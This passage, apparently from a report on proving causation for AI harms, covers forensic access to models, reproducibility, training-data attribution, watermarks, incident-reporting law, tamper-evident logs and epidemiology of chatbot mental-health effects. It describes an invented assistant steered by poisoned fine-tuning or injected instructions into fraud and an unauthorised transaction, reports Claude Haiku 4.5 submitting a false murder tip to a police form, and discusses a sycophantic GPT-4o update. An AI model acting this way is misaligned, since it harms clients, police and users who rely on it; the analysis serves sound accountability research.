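The terms of such reviews vary widely. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, although it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. A developer can also limit outside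 scrutiny before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before it came out.

An investigator who resamples a transcript must choose where to restart it, what to change, where to put the change and how many turns to run. Registering those choices in advance, as OpenAI did with its forecasts, would make it harder to select a convenient result. An outside team could then run the same edits on the same transcripts and add edits of its own.

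## Records and tracing: what an investigator can reach

Anthropic's investigators could read every step their models had taken and rerun the same models as often as they liked, while the lawyer for the man with the ulcer might have only screenshots from his phone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access means having the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. Grey-box access means having the logs, instructions and documents of a product built on the model, but not the model's internals. Black-box access means seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. Investigators often have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

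### One fraud, three investigations

In one invented example, a financial advice firm uses an assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant reads clients' histories, searches the firm's documents and can make transactions that pass automatic checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, instructions that an attacker hid in something the assistant read, a change to the model or a weakness in the checks.

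| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's maker (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| The advice firm (grey-box) | Prompts, client histories, document store, records of tool use and checks | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
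| The regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The steering was systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in what the model read | Low |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The maker can look for the cause inside the model. The firm can rule out some causes by rerunning old requests against its own documents and checks. By the time the regulator starts, the maker has updated the model, so the regulator may have to study a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate the original's answers. A surrogate can reproduce the steering without revealing where it came from.

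A "high" rating is too generous for the maker's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications, not automatic proof. The maker could check the finding by fine-tuning the model again without the suspect examples and seeing whether the steering stops. The maker also has an interest in the answer, because poisoned examples from an outside supplier would shift some of the blame to the supplier.

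The firm's finding is also narrower than it sounds, because the steering might have needed both the poisoned examples and the corrupted document. Each would then be a but-for cause, even though each company could truthfully say that its own part alone was not enough to cause the harm.

### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The model's working memory goes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The assembled context (the full text the model received) is lost when the request ends unless the software saves it. Messages to and from outside tools and the server's own memory are almost as short-lived. Logs last as long as the operator keeps them, and document stores survive but change as staff add and remove files. Weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the model's maker. If an injured person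 hires an expert months later, most of the surviving evidence will therefore belong to the likely defendant.

In the ulcer case, the assembled context could show whether the model received the message that mentioned warfarin. The screenshots would look the same either way. Chatbot software sometimes drops or summarises older messages to save space. If it dropped that message, the model could not have known about the drug without asking, and the fault lay mainly in the software around it, whereas the model was at fault if it received the message and overlooked it.

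A company can also replace a model without telling its users. An expert who tested GPT-4o a month after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version would have tested a different system under the same name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No standard for such records exists yet.

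### Running the same conversation again

Even the right version may answer the same question differently, because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the word it rates most likely, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes asking one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

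The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. The chatbot's answer about the man's knee could in principle have depended on how many other people were using it at that moment.

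The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later cut the overhead from about 61.5% to 34%. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extended the approach to servers that split a model across different numbers of processors. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could force a whole batch through the slower code and cut its throughput by 56%. A company is unlikely to accept that slowdown for every conversation just in case one ends in a lawsuit.

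Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a less demanding way to repeat a model's calculations exactly. Unmodified software produced the same numbers if the investigator knew the type of processor, the software versions, the model's numerical format, the number of processors sharing the work and the batch size. Most of these rarely change, so the server only has to record the batch size at each step. The method failed for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so an investigator might not need the original hardware. The test of a complete model used a small one with about four billion parameters.

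An ordinary chatbot's answer can be replayed exactly only if the server also saved the random seed, the number that determines the chatbot's random choices. An exact replay would be strong evidence that a particular version, given a particular context, produced a particular answer. This would settle an argument over whether a screenshot was genuine, but it would not show what caused the answer. Finding the cause requires transcript resampling, which compares rates over many reruns and so doesn't need exact replay. A silent update is therefore a bigger obstacle than random variation, because an investigator can't rerun a model that no longer exists.

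### Tracing behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution asks which examples taught a model to behave as it did. The direct test is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do this for every example, so most methods estimate the result with an influence function. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on an output q:

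influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how training on z changes the model's parameters, and ∇L(q) shows how changing the parameters would change the output's probability. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and its inverse corrects for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. A positive score means that removing z should make the output less likely.

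Suppose a model learns only the average of ten numbers, nine of which are 10 and one of which is 20. The average is 11, and retraining without the 20 would give 10. The influence function instead estimates 10.1 by extending the slope at 11 in a straight line. The error can be much larger in a large language model, because the curve is far less regular and H is too big to calculate exactly.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids one source of error by working back through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and predicted how it would perform without random sets of 1% of the examples. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of actual retraining, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing. Because the method also holds the starting point and the order of the examples fixed,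 it predicts how this particular model would have turned out, which is what a court needs to know when considering specific causation. Most methods instead predict the average over many possible training runs.

Accuracy falls as researchers remove more data. A method that works on random sets may also fail on the deliberately chosen set at issue in a lawsuit. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computing as the training run. That may be practical for one disputed answer from a small fine-tuned model, but the amount would be enormous for a leading model trained from scratch.

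Faster methods are much less reliable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact had come from. When one document taught each fact, the method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout, though the invented names were easy to match. Yu and colleagues then changed the scoring to focus on the few words that mattered in each document, which raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

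Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned. They trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the pattern or fact. In earlier work they cite, on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

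At that size, researchers can rarely check the scores by retraining. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) greatly reduced the storage the scores require in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the full gradient of a single training example takes 62.4 gigabytes, and their compressed version takes about 116 kilobytes. A million examples would then need 116 gigabytes and about 69 hours on one processor. But they judged the larger models' scores by how well the scores agreed with EK-FAC. EK-FAC did best in their retraining tests on the much smaller GPT-2, but it was one of the two methods that did no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's Gemma experiment. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or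 reweighting the data.

Repetition causes a legal problem as well as a technical one. If 50 documents contain the same dangerous advice, removing any one of them may change nothing, in which case none is a but-for cause, even though together they caused the behaviour. Tracing will help most when a small, unusual set of examples is under suspicion, as in the financial fraud, and the maker can afford to fine-tune again without them. It would probably help very little in the case of the man with the ulcer, because many web pages recommend ibuprofen for a sore knee, and for most people that advice is right.

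### Tying a text to a model

The man knows which chatbot he used, but someone who receives a phishing email usually doesn't know whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

The best evidence is a log that records the text, the account, the time and the model version. If the criminal changed a few words before sending the email, a search for similar text would probably still find the original. If the criminal reworded it completely, the search is much harder, because many users ask for similar emails. Searching the log also requires the company's help, and the victim may have to ask every company that offers such a model.

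A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words. In a common design, which researchers at the University of Maryland introduced in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two lists before each new word. The software nudges the model towards the "green" list. Someone with the key can later count the green words, G, in a text of T words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, ordinary text should be about half green, and the strength of the evidence is

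z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 140 words of a 200-word text are green, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance in about one in 100 million texts. If editing scrambles the pattern in half the words, about 120 will be green and z will fall to 2.8. Ordinary text reaches that level about once in 400 times, so an investigator who screens thousands of emails would get many false alarms. A text four times as long would bring z back to 5.7, but phishing emails are short. Rewording the whole text with another model removes the pattern almost completely.

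Even a clear watermark identifies only the holder of the key, and it can't distinguish between versions unless each has its own key. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can leave the watermark out.

"Fingerprint" can mean two things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods that compare two models to judge whether one derives from the other. Editing a text doesn't affect this comparison, but the method can't identify which model wrote the text. An investigator could use it if a company denied that its product was an adapted copy of someone else's model. Cankaya's fingerprint is the pattern of rounding errors that a particular combination of hardware and software leaves in a model's calculations. An investigator can use it to confirm that a company has described its system truthfully, but needs the recorded numbers, which aren't included when someone copies the text into an email.

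### Reporting duties and a false murder tip

Outsiders often depend on the developer to disclose an incident. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The California report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. Neither law requires developers to keep ordinary users' conversations.

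Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires more but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is shorter for deaths and widespread harm. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that other articles require these systems to record events automatically and require companies to keep the logs. The minimum is generally six months. These duties take effect in stages. They would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot that someone asks about a sore knee.

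A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help if discovery is slow. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

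The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but a more convincing one could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. The police had black-box access at most. They could see a few lines in a web form, and nothing suggested that an AI model had written them. Only Anthropic's own records connected the form to Claude, and a company that deleted such records after 30 days would have had no evidence left by the time anyone looked for it.

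Neither state's reporting law would have made much difference. Both mainly cover deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so a false tip that hurt nobody would almost certainly not have to be reported. A duty to check agents' actions on outside websites within a few days would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline.

### Better records, and the privacy objection

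A useful record of the man's conversation would contain the full assembled context, the model version, the standing instructions, the settings, the random seed and the batch sizes. Companies would also have to keep the old models. Storing them is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An outside expert could run tests on the developer's machines, which would reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights.

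The record also has to be believable, because the company that made it may be the defendant. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate software, beyond the AI agents' reach, record each call to a model or tool, each message between agents, each change to an agent's memory and each task an agent hands over. Every entry has a number and contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry's data that changes if anyone alters the data. Editing an old entry therefore breaks the chain, and deleting one leaves a gap in the numbers. The operator regularly publishes the latest hash, so it can't rebuild the whole chain later without being noticed.

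Before the system starts work, the operator also seals a statement of what it will record. A court could then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never promised to keep. The design is still a proposal, and it would not reveal actions that bypass the recording software.

Such records would help most when several agents share a task. Suppose two interchangeable agents can each make a fraudulent payment. If an investigator reruns the session with one switched off, the other makes the payment, so neither is a but-for cause. Sardianos and colleagues measure this with

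ρ = [v(all) − sum of v(each)] / v(all)

where v is how much the chance of harm falls when the investigator switches off all the agents or just one of them. Here v(all) is 1 and v(each) is 0, so ρ is 1, which means that the harm came from the combination. If the fraud instead needed two agents acting in sequence, switching off either would stop it, and ρ would be −1. An operator could otherwise spread a harmful act across many agents and argue that none of them made any difference.

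The objection to keeping these records is that they would contain some of the most private things people write. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one health conversation in 50,000, keeping the evidence for one injured patient means keeping 49,999 other people's medical questions too. Hackers could steal the records, and courts could order the company to disclose them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search on a scale that would be alarming if a company or a government ran it on private conversations.

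Some useful records, such as model versions and standing instructions, contain nothing about users. They should be kept for a long time, and privacy is no reason to delete them. Cankaya found that the size of the batch affected the result but other users' words never did, so replaying one person's conversation doesn't require anyone else's.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping proof of a conversation for longer than the conversation itself. The company could delete a conversation after a month but keep its hash, together with the model version. If the man had saved an exact copy, he could show that it matched the hash. The company would have to mix a random number into each hash, so that nobody could guess a short message and test the guess, and give the man that number so he could check his copy. It would also have to let users download the assembled context, since the screen might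 not show everything the model received.

This would protect most people's privacy, but it relies on patients saving conversations before they know they will need them. The man reached hospital three weeks after the chat, so a month's retention would have given him about nine days to ask the company to keep its copy. A phishing victim would be worse off, because only the criminal could have saved the conversation that produced the email.

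## Population studies: whether AI use causes the harm at all

If a family sues, claiming that months of talking to a chatbot caused their son's psychosis, the court will usually want evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis at all before it considers what happened to him. Even a complete log of his conversations may therefore not be enough to win the case.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that American judges consult on scientific evidence, explains that epidemiology focuses on this question of general causation. Epidemiologists study disease in populations and look for causes in three main ways. In a randomised trial, they decide by chance who gets the exposure, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. In a cohort study, they follow people who made their own choices and compare how many of the exposed and unexposed fall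 ill. In a case-control study, they start with people who are already ill, find similar people who aren't, and compare what the two groups did beforehand. This design suits rare diseases because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill.

Only the trial removes confounding by design. To judge the other kinds of evidence, epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. They check whether the association is strong, whether different studies agree, whether the exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether experiments support the link. They also check whether the exposure is tied to one particular disease, whether a mechanism is plausible, whether the link fits what is already known, and whether similar exposures have similar effects. An exposure has to come before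 the illness to cause it, but the other eight considerations only make it more or less likely that the exposure is the cause.

### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that more than 80 million people took it. They note that trials before approval can miss reactions that emerge only when larger and more varied groups of people take a drug for longer.

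An increase in heart attacks and strokes is hard to detect in such trials because people also have them without the drug. In a later Vioxx trial, about 0.8% of patients on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year. If a drug doubled that rate, a six-month trial would need about 7,800 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Even that many would be enough only if the drug raised the risk from the first pill. In British medical records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clear increase only among patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for more than three months.

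In 2000, a trial called VIGOR gave a strong warning about Vioxx. It assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, and those on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. But as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains, the trial had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The data could not show which drug was responsible for the difference, so Merck kept selling Vioxx.

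APPROVe tested whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps by comparing it with a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention* gives the relative risk as 1.92, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. The raw counts give about 1.8, but the published figure allows for how long each patient was in the trial. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

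This was good evidence of general causation, but a relative risk of 1.92 gives a probability of causation of only 48%, assuming that Vioxx never prevented such an event. A patient relying on this figure alone would narrowly fail to show that Vioxx more likely than not caused his stroke. The confidence interval for that probability runs from 16% to 68%, so the trial couldn't establish whether it was above 50%.

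The answer also depends on which events the researchers count. According to *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*, 19 APPROVe patients on Vioxx had a non-fatal heart attack, against six on placebo. The probability of causation for non-fatal heart attacks alone is 69%, although this estimate is based on only 25 cases. The table adds two estimates from the British records, and the same assumption applies throughout.

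| Evidence | People on Vioxx compared with | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, heart attacks | People on naproxen | about 5 | 80% |
| APPROVe, non-fatal heart attacks | People on placebo | 3.2 | 69% |
| APPROVe, all such events | People on placebo | 1.92 | 48% |
| British records, case-crossover | The same patients at earlier times | 1.83 | 45% |
| British records, case-control | People who had stopped taking it | 1.18 | 15% |

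For the case-control estimate, Moslemzadeh and colleagues matched 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 who hadn't. All had taken Vioxx at some point. In the case-crossover analysis, the researchers asked whether each patient was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This cancels out the effect of patient traits that don't change, such as genes.

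The case-crossover analysis could have detected the danger within two years of the launch, and the case-control analysis within three. Both had the benefit of hindsight, since the researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine. The two-year estimate, 3.94, is also suspiciously high, because doctors were increasingly prescribing the new drug, so a patient was more likely to be taking it in later months whether or not it did harm.

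Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. They also exposed evidence that the company had kept to itself. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a study of documents from the lawsuits, which found that data from the Vioxx trials had been manipulated to play down the risks. The published results of one trial left out some participants' deaths.

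### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Nobody has run a trial like APPROVe to test whether chatbots cause psychosis, but several trials have measured loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

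People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, and news coverage focused on this finding. But the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so on this question the trial was an observational study. It also had no group without a chatbot. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people.

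*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group. For 21 days, 183 participants either talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

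*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the trial closest to the question a court would ask. In it, 306 AI users gave up AI for 14 days and 319 gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (p = 0.028), which also socialised more. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use can make some people lonelier, but it isn't strong. Loneliness was one of three primary outcomes, which raises the odds of a chance finding, and participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to help. A court would also want proof of a more serious injury than two weeks of extra loneliness.

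Other trials found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among people using an AI tool designed to support well-being. Most effects on mood were tiny. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so a study without that comparison would have overstated the chatbot's effect.

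A chatbot's instructions may matter as much as the model. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women, compared ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be an empathetic listener, and a waiting list. The researchers concluded that the instructions, more than the model alone, shaped the benefit. So a trial of a supportive product provides little evidence about the safety of a general chatbot, and a lawsuit over one companion app can't rely on results from another without showing that the two are comparable. If some products help and others harm, or if users respond differently, the average effect can also be near zero even though some people were injured.

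### When distress comes first

Surveys are much larger than these trials, but most can't show whether AI use or distress came first. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, they found that daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They say this fits equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither causing the other.

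At least moderate depression affected 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of everyone else. Even if AI had caused the entire difference, the probability that it caused a given daily user's depression would be only about 19%. Schachtman's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* cites a warning by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto that relative risks between one and two are extremely hard to separate from bias. Most associations between chatbots and mental health are in that range.

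The link between AI use and depression also varies with the kind of use. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between depression and how often students used AI overall. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Unhappy students may turn to AI for company, so this difference could come from students' reasons for using AI rather than from its effects.

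In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) measured this kind of confounding directly. They gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. Those at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but 22% of them used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk users.

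Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, heavy users could still develop it more often than lighter users. In the survey, the elevated-risk group made up 47% of heavy users but only 26% of lighter ones. If people in that group were ten times as likely to develop psychosis as everyone else, heavy users would develop it about 1.6 times as often as lighter users. Anyone who mistook this difference for an effect of the chatbot would calculate a probability of causation of 37%, when the true figure would be zero.

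This can explain only a limited difference. Even if every case of psychosis occurred in the elevated-risk group, heavy users would have only 1.8 times the rate of lighter users. A relative risk of 4 would need some other explanation, which could be a real effect of AI use. But the limit could be higher than 1.8, because a short questionnaire measures risk crudely and the people most at risk within the elevated group may also be the heaviest users.

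Following people over time helps establish whether the AI use or the harm came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 responded. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The study used a statistical correction for the dropouts, which works only if its assumptions about them are right. It is also possible that someone whose friendships fall apart during the year turns to a chatbot as a result.

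### Delusions in medical records

Clinical studies examine much more serious harm but usually lack a comparison group. In a Danish study, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that 38 patients appeared to have suffered negative consequences, most often worse delusions. The records also described patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

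The researchers emphasise that the study doesn't establish a direct causal link. Its leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, nevertheless thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. A doctor can reasonably give that warning, since being careful is a small burden for a patient with schizophrenia, but a court should require more evidence before finding that chatbots cause delusions.

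Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had, in the raters' judgement, worsened a psychosis. It was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose AI use was unremarkable. But the raters judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

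To count a case in those categories, a rater had to judge from a doctor's notes that the chatbot had made things worse. The notes can't show how the patient would have fared without it. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode, which would make chatbot use seem especially common in those cases.

Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers note that this timing coincides with the model's sycophancy, but say their design can't establish causation. The timing is weak evidence because the months after the release made up 57% of the study period, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

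A single case can have several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania the paper attributes to drugs. Excerpts from his chats appeared to show the chatbot reinforcing his delusions and contradicting medical advice. The drugs may have started the episode, and the chatbot may have worsened or prolonged it.

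A chatbot could also make an illness begin earlier. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause as something necessary for the disease to occur at the moment it did, with other conditions held fixed. If a chatbot triggers a psychosis in March that would otherwise have begun in June, the chatbot is a cause under this definition. But a study that counted cases over the whole year would find no difference between users and non-users.

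### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest numbers come from OpenAI, which can search the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
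| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Buck and Maheux give a total of 700 million users for July 2025. At that total, the user shares would mean about 490,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and just over a million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

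These are counts of distressed people who use ChatGPT, and many would have been distressed without it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs. The counts also include some false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to accept to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users, false alarms would account for over 40% of the psychosis figure.

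Bergson and colleagues' estimate, 0.013% of patients, resembles OpenAI's only by coincidence, though they say it "converges with" OpenAI's. Their estimate is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, described a psychosis made worse by a chatbot, whereas OpenAI counts possible signs in a single week or message.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65% to 80% across these subjects. This estimate measures how well the replies follow OpenAI's guidelines, not whether users recovered. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

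### Unknown exposure and changing models

Vioxx researchers could look up prescriptions, but chatbot researchers usually have to rely on survey answers or doctors' notes. Suppose heavy chatbot use triples the risk of some illness and 60% of patients are heavy users, but doctors record this only half the time. Many heavy users are then counted as unexposed, and the relative risk appears to be 1.6 instead of 3. The estimated probability of causation falls from 67% to 38%, so poor records alone could defeat a valid claim. If doctors ask about chatbots mainly when a patient has delusions, the records can instead make a harmless product look dangerous.

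A Vioxx tablet in 2003 contained the same drug as one in 1999, but ChatGPT changes over time, so even perfect records of who used it would group together people who had been exposed to different behavior. Perlis and colleagues surveyed people between April 20 and May 27, 2025. Four days into that period, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within a week. Some people therefore answered before the update, some during it and some after, but the survey recorded only how often they used AI.

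The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The studies published since then have strengthened the case for investigating psychosis but haven't established general causation. The trial of giving up AI is better evidence of an effect, but only on loneliness.

### Studies that could settle more

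A developer could release a new model or feature to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. If 3 in 10,000 users would have a psychotic episode in that time with the old version, and the new one doubled the rate, researchers would need about 105,000 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the increase. No recruited trial has come close to that size, but a popular chatbot has enough users in a single city.

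Such a study compares two versions of a chatbot, so it doesn't show what would happen to people with no chatbot. This matters less in a negligence case, where the comparison is often with the same chatbot plus a safeguard. It would be wrong to give people a version that the developer suspects is harmful. Staggering a release that would happen anyway is easier to defend, if researchers watch for harm and can stop early.

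Researchers can also study changes that have already happened. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) analysed how users on several platforms responded when their AI companions were disrupted. OpenAI's 2025 update is another such change. If ChatGPT's earlier replies had been causing many psychotic episodes, new cases should have fallen among its heavy users after the update, compared with heavy users of a rival chatbot that hadn't changed. The comparison is needed because news coverage can alter how often doctors record chatbot use, whichever chatbot a patient uses. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a poorer test, since it lasted only days and psychosis may take weeks to develop.

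The case-crossover design from the Vioxx study would compare each patient's chatbot use just before diagnosis with their own use in earlier months, so fixed traits such as family history would cancel out. But nearly everyone's chatbot use has been growing, which would bias the result just as growing prescriptions did. Early psychosis can also keep people awake and talking to a chatbot all night, so heavier use just before a diagnosis could be a symptom rather than a cause.

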